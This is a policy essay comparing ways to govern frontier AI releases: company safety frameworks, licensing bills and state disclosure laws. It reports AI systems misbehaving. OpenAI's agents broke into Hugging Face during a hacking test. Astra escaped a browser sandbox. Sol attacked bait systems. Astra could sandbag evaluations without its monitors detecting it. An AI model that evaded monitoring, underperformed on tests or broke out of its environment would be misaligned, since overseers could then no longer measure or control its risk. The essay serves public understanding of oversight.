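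OpenAI followed in December 2023 with the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the plan that let the board reverse executives' decisions. OpenAI (2023) rated each model, before and after adding safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. To find the worst case, the company planned to test versions trained for misuse, and to repeat the tests whenever the effective computing power used to train a model more than doubled. It could release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and had to stop developing a model if its risk remained critical.

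Both companies have since rewritten their rules, OpenAI in April 2025 and Anthropic in February 2026, with amendments up to July. The table compares OpenAI's 2025 version with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Step | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Helping to make known chemical or biological weapons; helping to make new ones; being able to commit serious sabotage; automating research |
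| Test | Capability tests during development and before release | Tests and other evidence, set out in a Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for much stronger models |
| Required safeguard | At High, adequate protections before release; at Critical, during development too | The company's own plan for each threshold, plus a stricter standard that it recommends for the whole industry |
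| Sign-off | A group of senior staff recommends, company leaders approve or reject, and a board committee oversees | The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve |

Anthropic no longer promises to meet the stricter standard alone. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a threshold only if the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic changed this because the overall danger depends on every developer. It reasoned that if one company paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

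Anthropic still promises that, if it clearly leads its rivals, it will delay a model able to automate AI research until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar promise for cases where all its leading rivals have strong protections that it has yet to match. If it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose much the same risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the decision. The trust helps choose Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

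### Cybersecurity, from threshold to release

OpenAI's handling of cybersecurity in August 2026 shows the steps in practice. In 2023 its critical level covered a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. The 2025 version required this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems". Under both versions, a model also qualified if it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

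On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI had to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and better protection of the weights, and continued the rest. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in some training of the company's latest models. The pause followed a separate incident in which OpenAI's AI agents,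 while taking a hacking test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never paused parts of its development over safety before. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

Further tests settled the rating. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws published more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model was Critical.

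The safeguards had to address both criminals who might use Astra and harmful actions it might take without being asked. Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to extract forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also gave the models very hard hacking tasks and left surrounding systems open as bait. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI set up automated monitors to stop suspicious activity, and estimated that monitoring its internal work added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models.

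OpenAI concluded that these protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning, and initially limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. This speed supports the argument that companies can respond faster than a regulator. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that, when pushed to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors detecting it. This is a serious weakness for a framework that relies on tests to measure how dangerous a model is.

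### Judging one's own case

The main objection to this arrangement is that a company judges whether its own product is safe to release. OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran most of the tests, chose the safeguards and decided that they were good enough, and it stood to earn money from the release. It also decided whether a partial pause satisfied a rule that called for a halt. Even an honest company can misjudge evidence when one answer is much more profitable than the other. This objection applies even if companies follow their frameworks, because they could have written the rules too loosely.

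Defenders can point out that OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research, which suggests that a framework can make a company act against its immediate interest. They can add that Anthropic shows its full Risk Reports to at least 200 employees and lets staff report violations anonymously. They can also point to growing outside scrutiny. Anthropic must commission an outside review when both a model can automate AI research and the public report leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk, and the trust can request a review at other times. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their disagreements, but they cannot stop a release.

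Another reply is that a government would be biased too. Ball thinks a regulator would tend to defer to AI companies because they know more about the technology. He also expects doctors, lawyers, media companies and others whose work AI threatens to lobby the regulator to make AI less useful. These are reasons to be wary of regulators, but they do not make AI companies any more impartial.

Developers have conceded much of the objection. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that companies like itself should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and that public standards should set out when a model is safe to release. Anthropic went further in its 2026 policy, where it suggested that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

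### Certification by private bodies

Ball's proposal would bring in such third parties without giving the government control of each release. A legislature would set up a public commission to license several private organisations, each with its own safety standards. Developers could choose to join one, which would certify them if they met its standards and audit them once a year. Certification would apply to the whole company, so the developer would still decide when to launch a model.

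In return, certified developers could not be sued under tort law for harm that other people caused by misusing their models. Ball compares developers to telephone companies, which fraud victims cannot sue merely because the fraudster used a phone. He fears that without this protection, judges and juries with no expertise in AI would set the first real safety standards. The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, for example if the model escaped from a test and defrauded people.

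The danger is that developers would choose the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, Ball proposes that the commission could revoke the licence of a certifier that neglected its duties, which would end the legal protection of every company it had certified. One developer's disaster could therefore expose its competitors to lawsuits, so they would all have a reason to avoid a lax certifier. To keep the certifiers independent, Ball suggests requiring their staff to sell any shares in AI companies and limiting how many staff can come from the industry.

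This would be a real improvement on letting a company assess itself, but it relies on the commission being willing to strip several major companies of protection at once. Officials might hesitate to do that, and if they acted only after a disaster, the penalty would come too late for its victims. Joining would also be voluntary, so a developer that saw little risk of being sued could stay out and continue as before.

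The Economist's proposal leaves more to elected politicians. Published after the US government restricted two new models in June 2026, it criticised officials for seeming to invent rules as they went along. It argued that politicians should decide how much risk the country will accept, then "stand back" while industry bodies under government supervision handle the technical work, and it gave finance and electric power as examples. American stockbrokers, for instance, are regulated by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body overseen by a government agency. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, so a similar body for AI would leave developers less choice than Ball's certificates would.

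The Economist supported testing models before release and giving trusted institutions access first, but warned against holding models back for too long. If regulators withheld several generations of powerful models, the few people with access would gain great power, and everyone else would face a sudden leap in what AI could do when the models were finally released.

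## The view that a public authority should approve each release

Some people think a company should need official permission, or a license, before it releases a frontier model, as a drug maker does before it sells a medicine. OpenAI's chief executive recommended licensing to the US Senate in 2023, but Congress did not act. The idea returned in 2026, and by December members of Congress had put forward three bills that would let the government block a dangerous model. One of them would require approval before any advanced model's release.

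### The argument in 2023

At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked Sam Altman what rules he would write for AI. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. He suggested that one threshold might be a model's ability to help create new biological agents. The agency would also set safety standards, such as a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent experts would check that companies met them. Altman did not want the rules to burden small companies or open-source projects.

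Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, wanted a safety review before wide deployment, like the one the Food and Drug Administration conducts for drugs. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, disagreed with both men. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and leave enforcement to the agencies that already oversaw those fields. She pointed out that a chatbot recommending restaurants affects society differently from a system that helps decide who gets credit or housing.

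Her approach suits a system built for one purpose. It is harder to apply to a model like GPT-4, which could recommend a restaurant or, with the right tools, search for chemical compounds. The developer cannot know which use a customer intends.

Two months later, Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues made a fuller case in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). The 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They gave three reasons for acting before release. First, dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers may not find them until people are using the model. Second, misuse is hard to prevent once a model is in use, because people keep finding ways round its safeguards. Third, models spread quickly through theft, open release or imitation, so a regulator who waits for evidence of harm may be too late to control them.

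LLaMA's release in 2023 supports these reasons more strongly than Bing Chat's release that year. Microsoft could quickly correct the fault that users found in Bing Chat, but no regulator could have recalled LLaMA's leaked weights.

Anderljung and colleagues proposed that governments develop safety standards, require companies to register and report on frontier models, and ensure compliance. They considered licensing as one way to ensure it, alongside voluntary certification and a supervisor with power to impose penalties. They noted that governments already license aviation, drug manufacturing and banking, but warned that regulation could slow innovation or fall under the industry's influence.

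In September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley adopted the idea. In a framework published by Blumenthal's office, they proposed an independent oversight body to license companies that developed models as sophisticated as GPT-4 or made systems for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to test models before deployment, manage their risks, govern its data and report harmful incidents.

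Congress did not pass it. Interest in licensing then faded, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the federal government as having grown more worried about overregulation. Altman also changed his position. In May 2025, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval for powerful AI software would be "disastrous", The Washington Post reported.

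### Designing a licence

A legislature must first decide which models need approval. Computing power is easy to measure, but as Ball warned, a threshold based on it can miss powerful models. A threshold based on ability avoids this problem, but someone has to test a model to find out whether the law covers it. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) suggests using both measures and covering every developer, foreign or domestic, that wants to release a frontier model in the United States.

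The tester could be a government agency or a private firm. An agency can consult classified intelligence about weapons and hackers more easily, and does not depend on the developer for its income. The obvious candidate is CAISI, which already tests models when companies volunteer them. Sexton considers its budget of $15 million a year too little for systematic testing and wants at least $100 million, which is still less than the cost of building a single leading model.

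The alternative is to license private auditors, which the American bills call independent verification organisations. They might hire experts faster than the government, but in most proposals the companies they audit would pay them. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, also objected in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that audits under one draft could expose trade secrets.

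Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that the government start the testing and gradually hand it over to private testers. The advocacy group argues that no independent private market for this work exists yet and that one will take time to develop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with only about five frontier developers to examine, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

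The tester also needs a standard for judging the results. A strict standard would require the developer to show that its model is safe. A looser one would require the government to show that the model is dangerous, and an even looser one would require it to show that the danger is also imminent. The looser the standard, the easier it is to release a model that nobody fully understands.

Requiring approval means that someone must have the power to refuse it, and the law must specify what happens if that person is slow to decide. A regulator with too few staff will let models through unexamined if they may be released once a deadline passes, and will hold back safe products if they must wait for a decision. In its comments on one blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology warned that the requirement would bind companies only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep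 up with every release.

A company needs a way to challenge a refusal. A court could review the decision while the model stays off the market, or the law could require the government to persuade a judge before blocking a release. Sexton also wants decisions to expire after a set time and to be reversible where possible, and would let trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a model before the general public. The authority could then permit a limited release while it gathered more evidence, instead of having to choose between approval and a ban.

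### The proposals of 2026

Two developments revived the idea. During the summer, AI models broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The US government had meanwhile started controlling releases without a licensing law, by suspending access to one Anthropic model and clearing an OpenAI model for wide release. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, thought the OpenAI decision formalised a practice of government approval.

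Sexton argues for a law largely because of how officials made these decisions, which he describes as "ad hoc, relationship-driven". He says a fixed process would treat companies more equally. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, called for mandatory, independent audits and for binding safety standards set by the government, not AI companies. They wrote that voluntary openness reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

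Senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophes, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would also let the government block certain unsafe models, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests.

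Three bills then took more definite shape. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan later revised it, but Obernolte did not formally join the new version. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and later a draft. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. He had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that Congress had let social media companies regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake.

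Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer. They found that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Only MONITOR is a full licensing scheme, under which every release of an advanced model would need approval.

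Hashim and colleagues nevertheless rated SAFE AI the strongest, because it would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even staff used them. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of that development, a requirement that could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. A licence that applied only at release would not stop a company from using a dangerous model internally for months.

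Anthropic produced two plans of its own. In October it gave lawmakers one of them, a confidential draft bill. Politico obtained details of the bill, which Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) summarised. Under the bill, the government could act only against a "foreseeable, imminent risk" that a model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to stop the model.

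The following month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive called for legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company (Amodei, 2026). The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if it posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". This is a lower bar than the October draft's, because it requires neither a minimum number of casualties nor imminent danger. But Amodei also wanted a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

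He also proposed a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a much stronger model to improve its successors. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The wait is meant to prevent a cycle in which AI models build better AI models faster than people can understand them. Release approval alone could not prevent this, because the whole cycle could take place inside one company without a release.

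Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how long the wait would delay AI progress. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which modelled a wait that began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a company's models. Its median estimate was that AI would become able to fully automate AI research about two months later than it would without the wait, and to do nearly all white-collar work three and a half to five months later. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that the wait would give regulators a few extra months.

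| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a model | Grounds for stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Licensed private verifiers | The regulator, by withholding approval | No approval, no release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable danger; before most of the law takes effect, only an emergency |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Licensed private verifiers | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | Imminent catastrophic risk |
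| Anthropic's October draft | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk above set levels of death, injury or damage |
| Amodei's November plan | Government agencies or licensed outside testers | The government | Unacceptable risk to the public |

### One model under each set of rules

Suppose Congress passed each of these proposals on 1 January 2027, and on 1 October a company finishes a model called Kestrel. Kestrel can find and exploit flaws in the software that controls electricity grids. The company adds safeguards, considers them adequate and plans to release Kestrel to the public in December. An outside tester gets round the safeguards in two days. The tester thinks a skilled criminal could use Kestrel to black out a region, but has no evidence that anyone is planning to.

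Under MONITOR, the company would need the regulator's approval before the December launch, and the regulator could withhold it if it was unconvinced by the safeguards. The company would lose sales during the dispute, which would give it a strong reason both to fix the problem and to complain about the delay.

SAFE AI would offer less protection in 2027 than its rating as the strongest bill suggests. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, in July 2028. Until then, the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order, but *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, describes that power as being for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Kestrel might not qualify. If the company finished Kestrel in October 2028 instead, government evaluators would test it before the company's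 own researchers started using it, and the Secretary could block its release even if no attack seemed close.

The July version of FRONTIER would leave much to the private verifier. Sexton explains that a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. If the verifier considered the risk grave but not imminent, Kestrel could launch in December. Sexton criticises the bill because nobody would have to decide beforehand whether a model should be released.

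FRONTIER would also take time to start. It gives a new under secretary 180 days to write rules for licensing the verifiers (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026), so those rules might not be ready until the end of June 2027. The verifiers would then have to apply, hire staff and agree terms with developers before October. Trahan's revised bill keeps the government's power to block a dangerous model but sets no binding federal safety standards, which would make it harder to say exactly what Kestrel had failed to do.

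Anthropic's October draft covers cyberattacks, and a regional blackout could easily cause more than $1 billion in damage. But the evaluator would also have to find the risk foreseeable and imminent, and report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a judge. Evaluators would assess models periodically, so if an evaluator finished its assessment in January instead of November, the public would already have Kestrel.

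Amodei's November plan would let the government stop the launch because of the faulty safeguards, and restrict the company's own use of the model. If Kestrel was much stronger than earlier models, the company could not use it to improve later models until 30 November at the earliest, or 30 December under the longer wait.

Under MONITOR, the government could therefore stop Kestrel by doing nothing, while under the other proposals an official or a judge would have to act to stop it. This difference matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it often will be for a new kind of ability.

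### Capture and the advantage to large companies

Critics of licensing have long worried about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. Altman's testimony made them suspicious because OpenAI, already the leader, was proposing rules that later rivals would have to satisfy. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the falling cost of training would eventually make it impossible to restrict capable models to licensed developers. They also argued that licensing would concentrate the market, and that products relying on the same few models would share the same weaknesses.

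A licence that covered only frontier models would not stop many start-ups from competing, since hardly any can afford to build such models. The risk of shutting out start-ups would grow if training became cheaper and the threshold stayed fixed, because the law would gradually cover smaller companies. Open-weight developers have more reason to worry from the start, because a regulator who wants to be able to reverse every release would have trouble approving downloadable weights. Companies that sell access to hosted models would benefit from a refusal.

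Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive offered a plan for regulating the industry. Amodei (2026) had acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company's support for regulation led people to accuse it of seeking capture. The October draft gives the critics some support, because the developer that wrote it set narrow limits on the government's power to stop that developer's products and let evaluators take money from developers.

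Self-interest does not fully explain Amodei's November plan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas and developers to remain liable for harm even when they comply with federal law. Dean Ball's certification scheme, by contrast, would protect certified companies from some lawsuits. Under Amodei's approach, state officials and injured people could still act against developers if a regulator became too friendly with them.

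Congress could further reduce the risk of capture by paying the testers from public funds or from a fee owed by every developer, so that no company chooses or pays its own examiner. Blumenthal warned at the 2023 hearing that companies would "run circles around" an agency without enough money and scientific expertise. Low pay is a particular problem because the people best able to test a frontier model can usually earn far more building one.

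Penalties also have to be large enough to deter violations. FRONTIER's predecessor set them at $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner. For a company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, one such fine would cost little compared with a delayed launch.

### Approving models without an agreed test

Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues raised a different difficulty in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023). A licensing authority needs a measurable standard, but experts had not agreed on how to measure whether a model is safe or trustworthy. Some goals also conflict. For example, making a model refuse dangerous requests more often can make it refuse harmless ones too, as OpenAI found with an early version of GPT-4. A regulator that had to satisfy every goal might approve no releases or accept whatever the companies already did.

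Testing has improved since 2023, but the problem remains, partly because a model such as Astra can deliberately do badly on a test. Lifland, who supports giving the government power to block models, expects the state of risk assessment to make disputed judgements unavoidable.

Companies face the same uncertainty when they approve their own models. If nobody can reliably tell whether a model is safe, lawmakers still have to decide who takes the risk of being wrong. Lifland prefers the government because, despite "many huge problems" with its judgement, it has less reason than the developer to favour release. This argument is persuasive for harms to millions of people who never used the product, but less so for ordinary errors and rude answers, where users can complain, switch to another chatbot or learn to check what they read.

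Lifland's group also doubts that approving each model is the best way to slow dangerous development. It prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, since a regulator can measure computing power more easily than safety. But a regulator could not use such a cap to judge whether a particular chatbot was fit for release, so it would work better alongside a licence than in place of one.

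### Free speech

American courts are wary of rules that require permission before someone speaks or publishes. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued over rules that required a government licence to publish encryption software online. A panel of federal appeals judges ruled in 1999 that the rules violated freedom of speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. A developer who wants to publish model weights could make a similar argument.

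The comparison is imperfect because Bernstein wanted to share ideas in code that other mathematicians could read, whereas nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model's weights that way. Officials can also test whether a model could help someone attack a power grid without judging its opinions. The case against licensing would be much stronger if a regulator could refuse a chatbot because of its answers about politics or religion, so a law would be safer if it listed the dangers that justify refusal.

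In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require permission to show films only under strict procedural conditions. The censor had to quickly approve the film or go to court, had to prove that the First Amendment didn't protect it, and could hold it back only briefly before a judge ruled. If courts applied those conditions to AI models, Anthropic's October draft would come closest to meeting them, because the government would have to convince a judge first. MONITOR would need a short deadline for decisions and a quick appeal.

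### Political abuse

Sexton takes seriously the risk that an official with the power to stop dangerous models could also stop a model because its maker has annoyed the president. The government suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 after another company reported a way round the model's safeguards, without systematically establishing that Fable was more dangerous than its rivals. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities, yet officials treated it very differently. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time, and the government never explained why it later lifted the restrictions.

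Castro concluded that officials should not have a veto. Sexton replies that they already have one, and that a law could require evidence, equal treatment and published reasons, none of which the government had to provide when it used export controls against Fable. This reply is strong if the new process replaces the old powers. If Congress adds a licence but keeps those powers, a president could still use export controls against a company that had passed every test. Anthropic's October draft tries to prevent this by barring other departments from suspending a model under its framework, though the government might still have other legal powers.

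All three congressional bills put the regulator inside the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire at will. The July version of FRONTIER would let that secretary appoint the official who writes the rules and licenses the verifiers. Private verifiers would make it harder to invent a safety problem, but they could not make the secretary act on a real one. Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework called instead for an independent oversight body, which would give the White House less influence over each decision.

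## The view that law should require disclosure and audits but not approval

Some people think a company should be free to choose when to release a model, without official approval. The law would instead require the company to publish and follow its own safety rules, report serious incidents, let outsiders check its claims and answer for harm. Three American states and the European Union have passed laws along these lines.

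The main argument for this approach is that lawmakers know too little to write detailed rules. They risk locking in rules that do not work if they act early, and allowing serious harm if they wait. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see compulsory disclosure as a way to gather evidence for better laws later. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, compares the three state laws and calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

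### From a federal order to state laws

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first American attempt at this approach. It required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, how they protected the weights, and what their red teams had found. They did not need permission to train or release anything. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished a rule to make such reports routine.

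California's legislature tried to go further in 2024 with a bill, SB 1047. It covered models that passed the same computing threshold and cost more than $100 million to train, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Developers would have had to commission yearly audits and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the state could have sought penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat violation.

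Under SB 1047, no official would have checked a model before its release. The developer would have judged the risk, and the state could have sued if it disagreed. Critics still objected to the new liability, the shutdown requirement and a rule that cloud-computing firms check their customers' identities, according to another Carnegie Endowment (2025) report. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it singled out models for their size and cost, although smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

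Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out their principles without endorsing any particular bill. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, used many of these principles in a less strict bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. SB 53 does not ban dangerous releases or require audits.

In New York, as in California, legislators voted to ban dangerous releases, and the governor blocked the ban. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which prohibited releasing models that posed certain risks, in June 2025. The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December but negotiated amendments that removed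 the ban, cut the fines by 90% and brought the act close to California's law.

New York's negotiators also dropped an audit requirement. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes this to months of talks with heavy industry influence. Illinois then adopted an audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Technology companies lobbied hard against the bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them.

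### What the three states require

All three laws are mainly about catastrophic risk. California's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm would have to come from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition does not cover a chatbot that insults people, invents facts or gives dangerous scuba-diving advice.

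Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the strictest duties. In California, such a company must publish a safety framework that describes how it identifies dangerous abilities, reduces risks, protects weights and uses outside testers. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments. It must obey its framework, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Employees who work on these risks can report serious dangers to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate against them.

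The revenue test makes the laws less dependent on computing power, a measure that Ball criticised. A June 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper argued for regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models instead of picking out individual models. The state laws combine the two approaches.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
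| Largest developers covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Over $500 million in revenue; definitions closely follow California's |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | Company describes its own use of outside testers | Same, with a state office to oversee the law | Independent audit every year |
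| Fines | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Fines for violations, plus $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement |

A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that faces it under California's law. SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of up to $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing power.

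New York's law includes a requirement that resembles a licence. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the new oversight office's costs. But the statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the company can file it without proving that its model is safe.

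Illinois auditors will have to be independent of the developer. Carahsoft's *SLED Policy IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a technology supplier's summary, says they may have no financial interest in the developer, which must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. But the auditors will check whether a developer follows its own standards, so one with weak standards could pass. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objects that nobody yet has the infrastructure to do these audits credibly. The 2028 start date gives auditors some time to build it.

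Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois law to the rules for selling shares, under which a company must disclose risks but officials do not decide whether its shares are a good investment. An investor who ignores the warnings mostly loses their own money, but a cyberattack carried out with an AI model could hurt millions of people who never chose to use the model.

### What California's law would have revealed about GPT-4

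SB 53 would not have covered GPT-4 even if it had been in force in March 2023. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the law's computing threshold, and OpenAI's 2022 revenue was far below the law's $500 million threshold. The table shows what OpenAI would have had to tell the public, and what it could have kept back, if it had passed both thresholds.

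| Subject | OpenAI would have had to publish | OpenAI could have withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | A framework with danger thresholds, protections and a process for deciding on release | Passages that would expose trade secrets or weaken security, with a stated reason |
| The model | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Size, design, hardware, computing power and training data |
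| Dangerous abilities | Summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results | Test prompts, full results and unfavourable details outside the summaries |
| Outside testers | How far they were involved | The testers' own reports |
| Ordinary faults | Nothing | Tests for bias, false answers and privacy |
| Use by its own staff | Its general approach to the risks | Its actual assessments, which it would summarise confidentially for the state |

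OpenAI's system card already covered much of the middle column. The largest change would have been the safety framework, which OpenAI did not publish until December 2023, nine months after GPT-4's launch. With a framework in place, outsiders could have compared the test results with a standard OpenAI had set beforehand.

SB 53 would probably also have made OpenAI publish its report sooner. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is development or testing. Because Bing Chat ran on GPT-4, OpenAI would have had to publish its report by 7 February 2023, five weeks before the system card came out, though it would not have had to say that Bing used the model.

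OpenAI could still have kept secret almost everything it withheld. The law does not require a developer to disclose its model's size or training data, so OpenAI would not have needed to redact them. If it had redacted anything, it would have had to give the reason and keep the unredacted text for five years. No official would have had to check whether the redactions were justified.

### Europe's version

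The European Union's AI Act requires companies to disclose more. Since August 2025, companies that bring a new general-purpose model to the European market have had to publish a summary of its training data and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. They must also keep technical records that regulators can request, including the model's size and the computing power used to train it. Businesses that build on the model must be given information about it too. Companies that release open-weight models are exempt from some of these duties.

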